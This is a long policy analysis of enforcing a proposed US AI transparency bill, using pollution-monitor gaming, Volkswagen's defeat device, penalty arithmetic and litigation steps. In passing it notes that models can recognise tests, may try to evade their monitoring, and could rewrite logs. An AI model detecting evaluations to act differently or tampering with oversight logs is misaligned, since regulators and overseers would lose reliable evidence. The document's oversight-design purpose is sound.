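Accurate instruments are less useful if polluters know when they will be running. Many of the government's monitors for airborne particles have taken a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to estimate pollution around these monitors on both monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was widest when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the reductions.

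The average gap is small, and satellite readings of haze are only a rough guide to the air people breathe. But weather does not follow a six-day schedule, so the gap is hard to explain unless people are responding to the monitors.

Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from data such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

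The research that exposed Volkswagen's fraud was meant to show that diesel cars were cleaner in America than in Europe. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a team from West Virginia University, which in 2013 attached portable instruments to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly met the limit, which made a fault in the instruments unlikely. Both Volkswagens then passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

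After the team published its results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California retested them and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, more than a year after the results were published, when regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. The road test showed that something was wrong, but finding out what took pressure from a regulator. The AI office in the July text has no approval to withhold and no subpoena power, so it could easily fail to get more than a claim of technical problems from a company.

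### Which methods would work for AI

The closest AI equivalent of a road test is to use a released model for ordinary work and record what it does. Realistic conditions matter because some models also recognise tests. Outside researchers can do this fairly cheaply, and as in the Volkswagen case, they may find problems that nobody suspected. But an AI developer can ban a researcher's account, whereas the West Virginia team could test a car without Volkswagen's permission. If Congress protects the office's own testers from bans, it should extend that protection to outside researchers acting in good faith, who also need protection from lawsuits.

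Random timing could work better for AI than it does for air pollution, because an inspector can't measure past emissions but a developer may still have logs from past days. Developers would know roughly when their regular audits and IVO reports were due, and might comply more carefully around those dates. An assessor who checked logs from randomly chosen past days could still catch a developer that had switched off some of its monitoring in between. This works only if the developer has to keep its logs, and neither its staff nor its models can rewrite them.

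The EPA's warning signs also translate fairly well.

| What prompts the EPA to contact a factory | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A large change from the previous year | A dangerous-capability score that falls although the new model is stronger overall |
| Identical figures two years running | The same scores or wording for two different models |
| Little air pollution from a large stock of a chemical that evaporates easily | Almost no incidents despite heavy internal use of AI agents |
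| A report to another programme but not to the TRI | An incident report to a state or to CISA but not to the federal AI office |

Staff can use such checks to decide where to ask questions, but many of the irregularities they find will have innocent explanations. The checks can also waste time. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) had little success in using TRI data to find companies that were breaking other environmental rules, including those meant to prevent chemical accidents. The EPA office in charge of the accident rules called the approach "very inefficient and ineffective", according to EHS Daily Advisor. Benford's law would not help an AI office, because the office would have few developers to study and their test scores would all lie between 0% and 100%.

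The best cross-checks use records kept by someone other than the company that filed the report. When two factories disagreed about the lead leaving a sewage plant, the EPA could have asked the plant. An AI office could ask the cloud company that rents chips to a developer how much computing a test used, or ask a contractor how many hours it spent attacking a model's filters. But the office would need legal power to get answers from cloud companies and contractors as well as from developers.

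The Acid Rain Program's treatment of missing data may be the most useful idea to copy. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that skipped a test it could have run, tested the wrong version or lost the logs would have to treat the model as having the dangerous ability and apply the safeguards its framework sets for that case. The Under Secretary could probably impose this rule through the minimum requirements for frameworks. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

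A developer could still escape the worst-case assumption by running an easy test, since even a bad measurement would count. The agency would therefore need a list of acceptable tests, updated often. It should apply the assumption only to dangers for which a reasonable test exists. Otherwise developers would have to assume the worst about every imaginable danger.

### Where the comparison fails

Scientists could measure a Houston chemical plant's emissions by flying past it, but no outside sensor can register what a developer does with a model in-house. The main outward sign of a model's internal use is the electricity drawn by the computers running it. That might show that a data centre was busy, but not whether the model was writing advertisements or trying to evade its monitoring. Only the company, its staff or an assessor with access could tell the government which.

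Risk also has no agreed unit. A pound of lead is the same in Ohio as in Texas, so the EPA can add up reports, compare factories and show that a figure is wrong. If one developer reports a 12% score on its biological weapons test and another reports 30% on a different test, nobody can tell from those numbers which model is more dangerous. An AI office can check things that have units, such as test runs, hours of computing, and days between an incident and its discovery, but a developer could report all of those accurately and still release a dangerous model.

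Factories report pollution that has already happened, whereas a developer's account of catastrophic risk is largely a forecast, and a false forecast would rarely be exposed by later events. If a developer put the chance of a disaster at one in a million when it was really one in a hundred, there would still be a 99% chance that no disaster happened and the estimate appeared to be right.

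## How large penalties should be

The government will miss most false forecasts of risk and some invented test scores and unreported incidents. Fines in the cases it wins therefore have to be large enough to make up for the cases it misses.

### The basic rule

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968. Suppose a company gains an amount g by breaking a rule and has a probability p of paying a fine F. Its average net gain is g − pF, so a fine removes that gain only if it is at least g/p. If the company gains $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine has to be at least $50 million.

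The probability that a company pays a penalty depends on whether someone notices the violation, an attorney general sues, and the government wins or settles. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 50% and 80%, the company has a 20% chance of paying. F is the amount the company pays, which is often well below the legal maximum.

Congress can raise the chance that a violator pays, as well as the fine itself. If better protection for whistleblowers doubled that chance to two in five, the necessary fine would halve. ARI objects that the July text gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, and adding one could likewise reduce the fine needed. Larger fines can also bring in more informants if informants receive a share. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million.

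### What the July text would charge

The bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sets these civil penalties:

| Violation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, audits, transparency reports or incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| For very large developers, breaking most duties connected with an IVO, or misrepresenting or omitting something material in the response to its assessment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
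| For large developers, operating a frontier model without a current registration, registering false information or paying the fee late | $10,000 a day |
| Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day |

Anyone who wilfully defies an emergency order could also face up to 10 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The $1 million ceiling is the same for a company with $5 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion. The July text also lists no factors for judges to use in choosing an amount below the ceiling. The FTC Act requires courts to consider the company's culpability, its record, its ability to pay and the penalty's effect on its business. Congress could copy that list and add the danger that the false or missing information concealed.

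The registration penalty is a fixed $10,000 a day, so a judge apparently could not reduce it for a trivial mistake. A developer that forgot to pay a $1,600 registration fee would owe more than six times the fee every day. A developer that hid an investor with a stake in its auditor would owe the same amount, or $3.65 million a year, which might be less than it gained by hiding the investor.

The July text also doesn't make clear how to count violations. It bans making a false statement in a transparency report, so a developer could argue that it broke the ban once, on the day of publication, and owes at most $1 million. The government would reply that the violation continues until the developer corrects the report. If the report contained five false scores, the government might also count five violations a day. If the report went uncorrected for 120 days, the maximum penalty could therefore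 be $1 million, $120 million or $600 million. Congress should specify that a false report is a continuing violation and state whether each false statement in it counts separately.

### The same false report under different laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the fine does not increase with each day a violation continues. New York's legislators originally passed a RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act cuts these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's fines are probably on a similar scale, because MultiState found that its enforcement mechanisms closely match those of the other two states.

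When a company breaks an FTC rule or order, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, a maximum it set in January 2025. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The FTC can sometimes count each affected customer separately too, so the total can be far higher.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Supplying misleading information in response to a request counts as a violation.

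Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue knows that its new model has failed a biological weapons test. It should spend several months adding safeguards under its framework. It reports a pass, releases the model early, and makes an extra $500 million from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. The false report goes uncorrected for 120 days, and the company has a one-in-five chance of paying a fine.

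At $1 million a day, the maximum fine under the July text is $120 million. The expected cost is $24 million, so the company gains $476 million on average by lying. The fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be punished, because the maximum is less than a quarter of the gain. The company takes in about $137 million a day, so one day's revenue would cover the whole fine.

Under the basic rule, the fine is $500 million divided by one-fifth, or $2.5 billion. That is 5% of the company's yearly revenue, or about $21 million for each day the report stood.

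| Rule | Maximum for this report | Expected cost at one in five | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | Impossible |
| FTC, one violation a day | $6.4 million | $1.3 million | Impossible |
| July text, one violation a day | $120 million | $24 million | Impossible |
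| 3% of yearly revenue | $1.5 billion | $300 million | One in three |
| 5% of yearly revenue | $2.5 billion | $500 million | One in five |

These figures assume that a court imposes the maximum and treats the report as one false statement. The July text would deter the same company from publishing a false report if the lie gained it less than $24 million, whereas SB 53 would deter it only if the gain were less than $200,000.

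### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A court should base the fine on what the company could reasonably have expected to gain when it lied, because the actual gain will usually be unknown. An early release might bring in customers, raise the company's valuation before it sells shares, or do nothing. If it has a one-in-ten chance of earning $5 billion and otherwise earns nothing, the expected gain is $500 million. In nine cases out of ten the court would find no gain, so a fine based on actual earnings would usually be far too small.

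A company that gets caught may also lose customers and investors. If R is that loss, the condition becomes p(F + R) ≥ g. A reputational loss of $1 billion would cut the fine needed in the example to $1.5 billion. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that had faced enforcement for misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies' reputational losses were more than seven times their legal penalties.

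But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found little sign of a separate reputational loss when companies broke environmental laws. Their share prices fell by roughly the cost of the legal penalties. One likely reason is that investors and customers avoid companies that cheat them, while pollution mostly harms other people. Misreporting a model's score on a biological weapons test is closer to pollution, because the harm would also fall mostly on other people, so Congress should not rely on market losses for most of the punishment.

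The rule also fails when the company can't pay. A start-up with $300 million in assets would be little more deterred by a $2.5 billion fine than by a $300 million one. Very large fines may also make governments more willing to settle and judges more reluctant to impose the full amount. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a forfeiture that was "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The Court has not settled whether that protection extends to companies. High maximum fines would be easier to defend in court if Congress stated in the statute that they reflect how hard it is to detect false disclosures.

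Heavy fines can make companies disclose less, which is the most important failure for a transparency law. Suppose each figure in a report has a 1% chance of containing an honest error. A report with 200 figures then has an 87% chance of at least one error, while a report with 20 figures has an 18% chance. If any error could cost $2.5 billion, a sensible lawyer would advise cutting the report to 20 figures. The company might also run fewer tests, since it cannot knowingly misreport a result it never obtained.

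Congress should therefore reserve very large fines for deliberate or reckless lies and concealment. How well that works depends on what the government has to prove about the company's state of mind.

### What counts as a false statement

The July text's general ban on false statements covers only transparency reports and applies only if the developer acted knowingly. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But it also prohibits conveying a "false impression", so a developer that published a 12% score and hid an earlier score of 26% could break it even if the 12% was accurate.

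The good-faith exception adds little to the requirement of knowledge, because a company that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. The exception might protect a developer that rounded a score or made a detail less precise to avoid helping attackers. In other cases, it mainly adds another issue for the two sides to dispute.

Proving what a company knew can be difficult. Suppose an engineer knows that a score is false, but the manager who publishes the report does not. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England had known. In 2010 another appeals court rejected that approach in a fraud case against a government contractor. Under the 2010 ruling, a developer could protect itself by keeping the report's authors away from the raw results.

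The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, has a better definition of "knowingly" that includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The risk in copying it is that a hostile official could call an honest judgement reckless, because testing methods are new and experts disagree about them. The good-faith exception would then be useful, because it would protect a developer that had checked its results properly but turned out to be wrong.

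SB 53 more broadly bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in interviews and blog posts. It has a similar good-faith exception but does not require proof that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading. The July text would probably replace this ban and its small fines with a narrower rule and larger fines.

Other provisions of the July text cover some of the remaining documents, with inconsistent standards of fault.

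| Where the false statement appears | What could reach it | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | The July text's ban on false statements | Knowledge, with an exception for reasonable good faith |
| Framework | No ban on falsehoods, but failing to do what the framework promises is a violation | None stated |
| Registration statement | The $10,000-a-day penalty | None stated |
| A very large developer's report to the government on its IVO's findings | The ban on material misrepresentations and omissions | None stated |
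| Incident report or quarterly internal-use summary | The federal false-statements law | Knowledge and wilfulness |
| Answers to a compliance auditor | No express ban; the federal law might apply because the government receives the audit | Knowledge and wilfulness |

A very large developer could therefore owe $1 million a day for an innocent but material mistake in its response to an IVO, and nothing for the same mistake in a transparency report. Congress should apply the same standard to every document. It should also require developers to correct a report they later find is wrong, because the July text bans knowingly making a false statement but does not expressly ban leaving one online.

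The federal false-statements law could lead to a larger fine than the July text. A company that breaks it can usually be fined up to $500,000, but another statute lets the court instead impose a fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime. In the example, that would be $1 billion, more than eight times the July text's $120 million. An individual who breaks the false-statements law can go to prison for up to five years.

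Prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), they would also have to prove to a jury any facts that raise the maximum fine, such as the size of the gain. Courts have sometimes applied the law to statements made to private parties about matters that a federal agency oversees, so it might cover a report on a company's own website. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty about this by requiring developers to file a copy of each transparency report with the Under Secretary.

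Some misleading disclosures will go unpunished under any standard of fault. METR criticised how Anthropic publicly described its research speedup, but the wording was consistent with the company's private estimate, so the government would struggle to prove that the statement was knowingly false. The July text's ban on such statements also might not apply, because it covers transparency reports and Anthropic made the statement in a broader risk report. A request for clarification would have been more useful than a fine.

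### Missing, late and vague disclosures

Anyone can see when a developer has not published a framework. If the government is willing to sue, the developer will almost certainly have to pay, so the fine only has to exceed what it gains by not publishing. A maximum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, should be enough for most companies.

A missing incident report is much harder to notice. Suppose a developer thinks that hiding a theft of model weights will save it $40 million in lost contracts, and that it has a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine. To deter the developer, the fine has to reach $400 million. At $1 million a day, that takes 400 days, so the July text might not deter a developer that expected to be found out within a year. The penalty for concealing an incident should be as high as the penalty for lying about one.

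Late filings should carry lighter fines that grow each day, so that a developer that has missed a deadline always has a reason to file the next day. The amount should depend on the document, because a week's delay does little damage for a framework but could make a report of stolen weights useless. For a first late framework or audit, $10,000 a day for two weeks would be a reasonable start. A developer that knowingly delays a report of stolen weights should face the full $1 million ceiling from the first day.

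Fines work badly against vague disclosures. A developer can reasonably say that it did not know "appropriate testing" was too vague, and courts generally require the government to give fair notice of what a law forbids. The agency should first tell the developer which passages fall short and give it 30 days to fix them, and seek a fine only if it doesn't. Congress would have to grant the power to order corrections, since the July text does not give it to the Under Secretary.

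The July text may also fail to penalise developers whose frameworks break the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The $1 million fine applies to a developer that "violates this section", meaning the section with the main disclosure duties. The power to set the minimum requirements is in a different section, and the framework duty does not mention them. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must meet these requirements, so the omission looks accidental. A court might read the two sections together, but a developer with a vague framework would have a decent argument that it owed no fine. Congress could fix this by adding a reference to the requirements to the framework duty.

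### Daily fines or a share of revenue

Daily fines encourage quick corrections and are easy to calculate, but they depend on how long a violation lasted, which may have little to do with how serious it was. At a maximum of $1 million a day, a developer that forgot to list one of a model's supported languages for three years could be fined nearly $1.1 billion, while one that lied about a weapons test, released the model and corrected the report three days later could be fined at most $3 million. Daily fines also do little to deter a lie if the developer gets most of the benefit on the day of release.

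Setting the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue lets the same law deter companies of very different sizes. A high maximum does not have to lead to enormous fines. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X, the social media company, €120 million for breaking the act's transparency duties.

But revenue can be a poor guide to what a company gains by lying. Alphabet had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising, so a maximum penalty of 3% of revenue would be over $12 billion. A specialist AI developer with $2 billion in revenue would face a maximum of $60 million for the same false report. It might gain just as much, because investors value it for what its models may earn later.

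Congress could reduce this problem by basing the maximum fine on yearly revenue or yearly AI development spending, whichever is higher. The July text already uses both figures to sort developers into tiers. Under a 5% rule, a laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on AI development and had almost no revenue would face a fine of up to $150 million rather than close to zero.

Courts could also fine developers according to their gain. The EPA routinely sets penalties this way, using a financial model to estimate how much a polluter saved by delaying or avoiding the cost of compliance, then adding an amount for the seriousness of the violation. The value of releasing an AI model two months early is harder to estimate than the price of a filter, so a percentage is still useful as a ceiling. Below that ceiling, judges could start from the expected gain and the difficulty of detecting the violation.

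### Making executives sign

Shareholders bear most of a company fine, and the executive who pushed for an early release may have left by the time the company pays. Personal certification would give that executive more to lose. The July text requires signatures from the lead auditor and the lead IVO assessor, but not from anyone who runs the developer.

The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they did so willfully. Many executives now ask the managers below them to certify their own parts of the accounts, which gives investigators a record of who vouched for each part.

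The case of HealthSouth, a hospital company, shows how a certification requirement can fail to hold top executives responsible. Its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was the first to stand trial on a charge of false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. At an AI company, the blame could similarly fall on a head of safety who signed the report but had no power to delay the release, and good candidates might refuse the job as a result.

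The chief executive should therefore sign the report and certify that the company made a reasonable effort to check it. The standard of knowledge should be the same as in the ban on false statements, so that an honest mistake does not become a crime. New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies require the highest-ranking executive and the head of security each year either to certify that the company materially complied or to sign a statement of where it did not. This choice is useful because it gives an executive who knows about a problem an alternative to lying or refusing to sign.

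### Discounts for coming forward

A developer that discovers a false statement in its own report has to decide whether to admit it. Existing laws reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. Damages under the False Claims Act are normally triple the government's losses, but a court can reduce them to double if the company reports the fraud within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions, the EPA can waive the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness, but can still collect what the company gained from the violation.

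The discount has to be large to make confessing worthwhile. If the fine is F and a company that stays silent has a chance p of paying it, silence costs the company pF on average. With a discount of d, a company that confesses pays (1 − d)F, which is less than pF only if d is greater than 1 − p. If the chance is one in five, the discount must be more than 80%. Halving the $2.5 billion fine in the example would not be enough, because the company would pay $1.25 billion if it confessed and an average of $500 million if it stayed silent.

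With a 90% discount for confessing, the company could lie, earn its $500 million, confess, pay $250 million and keep the rest. A company that lied deliberately should therefore always have to give up its whole gain. But confessing would then cost $500 million, the same as the expected cost of staying silent.

Congress can avoid this problem by setting the ceiling somewhat higher than the basic rule requires. At 6% of revenue, the maximum penalty in the example is $3 billion, and staying silent costs the company $600 million on average. Confessing and repaying the $500 million is then cheaper, and the company still gains nothing from the lie. This works only if courts are willing to impose close to the maximum on companies that stay silent.

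A developer that finds an honest mistake of its own and corrects it within, say, 10 days should pay no fine, because even a small fine would give its staff a reason not to look for mistakes.

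## How an enforcement case would proceed

Under the July text of the U.S. House bill, a fine requires a lawsuit, which only the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can file.

This invented case is set in 2029. A very large developer has promised in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in a biological weapons test. It publishes a transparency report giving one model's score as 12% and releases that model the same day. Three months later, its IVO finds logs showing that the 12% came from an older version. The released version scored 26%, and the manager who approved the report had seen that score.

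| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | Publish the false score and release the model | Developer |
| 11 June | Send a supplemental report withdrawing an earlier favourable finding | IVO |
| 2 July | File a response with Commerce | Developer |
| 27 August | Send the evidence to the Justice Department | Under Secretary |
| 3 December | Sue, and ask for a preliminary injunction | Attorney General |
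| February 2030 | Order the developer to correct the report | Judge |
| Late 2032 | Find that the developer broke the law | Jury |
| Early 2033 | Set the fine | Judge |

The July text sets deadlines only for the IVO's supplemental report and the developer's response. The later steps could take much longer or never happen.

### From the IVO to the Justice Department

An IVO can refer violations directly to the Attorney General, but only violations of the bill's section on independent verification. The ban on false transparency reports is in a different section. If the IVO reported the false score anyway, the developer might accuse it of breaking its confidentiality agreement. The IVO could refer the case more safely if the developer had repeated the 12% in its response to an earlier assessment, because a material misstatement in that response violates the verification section. Congress should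 let IVOs refer any violation of the act.

The Under Secretary would still receive the supplemental report, and could ask for the material behind it or order another IVO to repeat the test. But the Under Secretary cannot fine the developer, sue it or order it to correct the report. The Under Secretary can only take the case further by writing to the Attorney General, which the July text does not require. The case could also stall because no one is available to handle it.

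The Justice Department can see the IVO's full report and supporting material, but the July text gives it no power to demand other records before suing. A criminal investigation would allow grand jury subpoenas, though secrecy rules generally keep that evidence from lawyers preparing a civil case. Engineers who ran the test could supply some of the missing information, but they would risk their jobs.

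The Attorney General can also decline the case without giving a reason. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. Delay can also prevent a suit, because the government normally has five years from a violation to sue for a civil penalty, even if it discovers the violation late. In this case the government could argue that each day the false report stayed online was a new violation.

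### What happens in court

The Attorney General would probably make two claims. The first is that the developer published a score it knew was false, so the government would have to prove that the developer knew. The second is that the developer broke its own framework by releasing a model without the promised safeguards after it had scored above 20%. The government could prove the second claim without showing what anyone knew, and the test logs and release date might be enough.

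Once the lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This would give the government the investigative power that the Under Secretary lacked. The judge can keep details of the weapons test out of the public record. The IVO's report probably would not be enough on its own, since the developer could insist on questioning the people who did the work, and they would then have to testify. An expert would also have to explain to the jury why it matters which version the developer tested.

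The model is evidence too, but the July text does not require developers to keep old versions. A company that expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, so the Under Secretary should send the developer a written warning as soon as the IVO reports the problem. The developer then cannot claim to have deleted the files innocently.

At trial, the government has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury decides whether the company broke the law, and a judge can then set the fine. Most cases settle before trial. Federal civil cases that do reach trial often take about three years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

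A preliminary injunction could get the report corrected within weeks. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency seeking one has to meet the ordinary test unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Among other things, the government would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would probably cause irreparable harm. A false score on a weapons test might cause such harm, but a wrong list of supported languages would not.

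The judge could also order the developer to follow its framework, which would mean withdrawing the model until it had added the safeguards. But the Attorney General would have to argue for this carefully, because only the Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Attorney General warned of an imminent attack, the developer could reply that the lawsuit was an attempt to get around that rule. The Attorney General would be safer arguing only that the developer broke its promise.

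### Depending on the Attorney General

Under this arrangement, two departments must act before a case reaches court. If each independently pursued 70% of sound cases, only 49% would get there. The President can direct both departments, so the White House could protect a developer by having either one do nothing.

The court process mainly protects a developer that the White House dislikes. The judge does not answer to the President, the developer can challenge every piece of evidence, and a jury has to agree that the developer broke the law. These protections are worth the delay when the fine could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But they would remain even if the Attorney General did not have sole control over whether the federal government sues. At a minimum, Congress should require the Attorney General to answer each referral within, say, 90 days and to explain any refusal to the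 congressional committees that oversee the law.

### When a state sues

State attorneys general are the July text's main safeguard against federal inaction, but they have to sign up twice to get all the reports and rights to sue that it offers them. One sign-up gives them incident reports and internal-use summaries, along with the right to sue over frameworks and transparency reports. The other gives them IVO reports and the right to sue over breaches of the verification duties. A state that had signed up only for incident reports could sue over the 12% score but would not receive the IVO report that revealed it. Even a state that had signed up for both might lack evidence, because only the Under Secretary and the Attorney General have an express right to the IVO's supporting material.

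Suppose a state attorney general decides in October 2029 not to wait for the Justice Department. Before suing, the state must send written notice and a copy of its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary. It can sue immediately afterward, and if advance notice is not feasible, it can send the notice on the day it sues. The U.S. Attorney General can then join the case, speak on any issue and appeal, but the state still runs its case.

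The state loses that control if the Attorney General files a separate federal suit, because the court must then pause the state's case on every violation the two suits share. If the Attorney General sues first, no state can bring a new case over the same violations until the federal one ends. These limits are sensible because a developer should not have to defend itself against the same claim in 30 courts at once. But the 1998 children's online privacy law, which has a similar bar on new state suits, does not pause a state suit that is already under way.

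A weak federal suit could therefore block a strong state one. Suppose the state asks for $200 million, and the Attorney General sues over the same false score and settles for $1 million eight months later. The July text restarts the state's case if the court dismisses the federal one "without a binding resolution on the merits". A settlement that the judge enters as a final judgment would probably count as a binding resolution, in which case the state would get nothing for that violation. Judges can reject a settlement but usually defer to the government. The state would also have no guaranteed right to object, because the bill lets the Attorney General join a state's case but gives states no right to join a federal one.

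During the pause, the state could still pursue the broken framework if the Attorney General had sued only over the false score. It could also use its general consumer protection law, as California has against OpenAI. Congress could close most of the remaining gap by letting the judge restart a state's case if the federal one has made no real progress in six months, and by giving the state a right to be heard on any settlement.

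It should also fix a wrong cross-reference. The section on transparency reports bars new state suits when the Attorney General sues under a particular subparagraph, but that subparagraph is the one that gives states their power to sue. A state could therefore argue that the bar never applies, although a court would probably follow the obvious intent.

### Whether the office could impose fines itself

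Congress could try to avoid depending on the Justice Department by letting the Under Secretary fine developers directly. The Seventh Amendment makes this difficult, because it preserves the right to a jury in civil cases of the kind English courts of law traditionally heard.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the right to a jury trial to fines imposed by an agency. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, mainly because a civil penalty is meant to punish, which makes it a remedy for a court of law. The charge also closely resembled common-law fraud.

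A fine for knowingly publishing a false test score would have both features, so the office almost certainly could not impose one by itself. It would have a better argument for imposing its own fine on a developer that failed to publish a framework, since the Court has let agencies decide some cases that have no common-law counterpart. But the Court warned in *Jarkesy* against reading that exception too broadly.

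A Supreme Court ruling of 4 June 2026 left agencies another way to impose fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the FCC could issue such orders without a jury because they do not bind anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company that refuses to pay owes no interest or extra penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The FCC cannot collect the money itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue for it within five years and prove the whole case to a jury. A company can instead pay and appeal, as AT&T did, but the appeal has no jury and the judges defer to the FCC on the facts.

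Congress could give the AI office the same power. In the invented case, the Under Secretary could then hold a hearing and publish a $90 million penalty order in September 2029. Under the July text, the only step would be a letter to the Attorney General. The developer might pay to end the matter. If it refused, the public would still know what the office had found, and the Attorney General would find it harder to drop the case quietly.

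An order like this would do little against a developer that expected the Attorney General not to sue. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may make companies more willing to refuse payment, now that they know an FCC order has no binding force. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties* notes that the Justice Department now has to prove these cases itself and, at the time of writing, had not issued a formal policy on which ones it would bring.

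Congress could solve this more directly by letting the office go to court with its own lawyers, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. The developer would still have a judge and jury, and the people who understood the evidence would decide whether to sue. The office would need trial lawyers beyond the five lawyers in the staffing estimate, and the President could still tell it to drop a case. Even so, this would remove one of the two points at which a sound case could be quietly dropped.

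### Correction orders

The developer in the hypothetical case could correct its report in an afternoon, but under the July text nobody can force it to without going to court. The November revision would add correction orders. *Jarkesy* should not be an obstacle, because an order to fix a document resembles an injunction more than a fine, and injunctions carry no right to a jury.

With this power, the government could have ordered the developer in July 2029 to publish the 26% score, explain the error and produce the records behind its other scores. If the developer refused, a lawsuit over the refusal could be much simpler than one over the original lie, because the main issue would be whether the developer had obeyed the order. For this to work, the final text has to make disobeying the order a separate violation. It should also give the developer a short period to challenge the order, because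 the office may have misread the evidence.

Correcting the report would leave the model on sale. If the government also ordered the developer to withdraw the model, that order could be subject to the same restriction as the Attorney General's injunction.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model without waiting for any lawsuit, but has to find that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A score of 26% on one test would be thin evidence for that. Suppose that on 4 June the IVO also discovers an easy way round the model's filters, and sees signs that someone is using it to work on a pathogen. The emergency process could then run as follows:

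1. By 7 June the IVO refers the matter to the Secretary.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explains in writing why there is no time.
3. On 15 June the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It needs only a preliminary determination of risk and lasts at most 45 days, until 30 July.
4. By 25 June the developer can apply for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce has to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
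5. After that decision, the Secretary has seven days to issue a final order with a full written finding, or less if the 45 days run out first. If the Secretary misses this deadline, the provisional order lapses.
6. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but has to make a new finding based on the current facts.

The order can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could block biology questions from unverified users without restricting anyone else's access. If the developer could remove the danger itself, the order has to describe how. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by releasing a slightly altered version. It would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

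Except for constitutional challenges, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A developer that earned $10 million a day from the model could lose $450 million over that 45-day period. The hearing might not reassure the developer much, since the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which must move quickly. The order normally stays in force during the challenge, and the judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

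A developer has to obey a final order while challenging it or risk heavy daily fines. It cannot wait for the government to sue and then argue that the order was invalid. The criminal penalties for wilful violations also apply to anyone who wilfully directs someone else to break the order.

### Whether emergency orders belong in a transparency law

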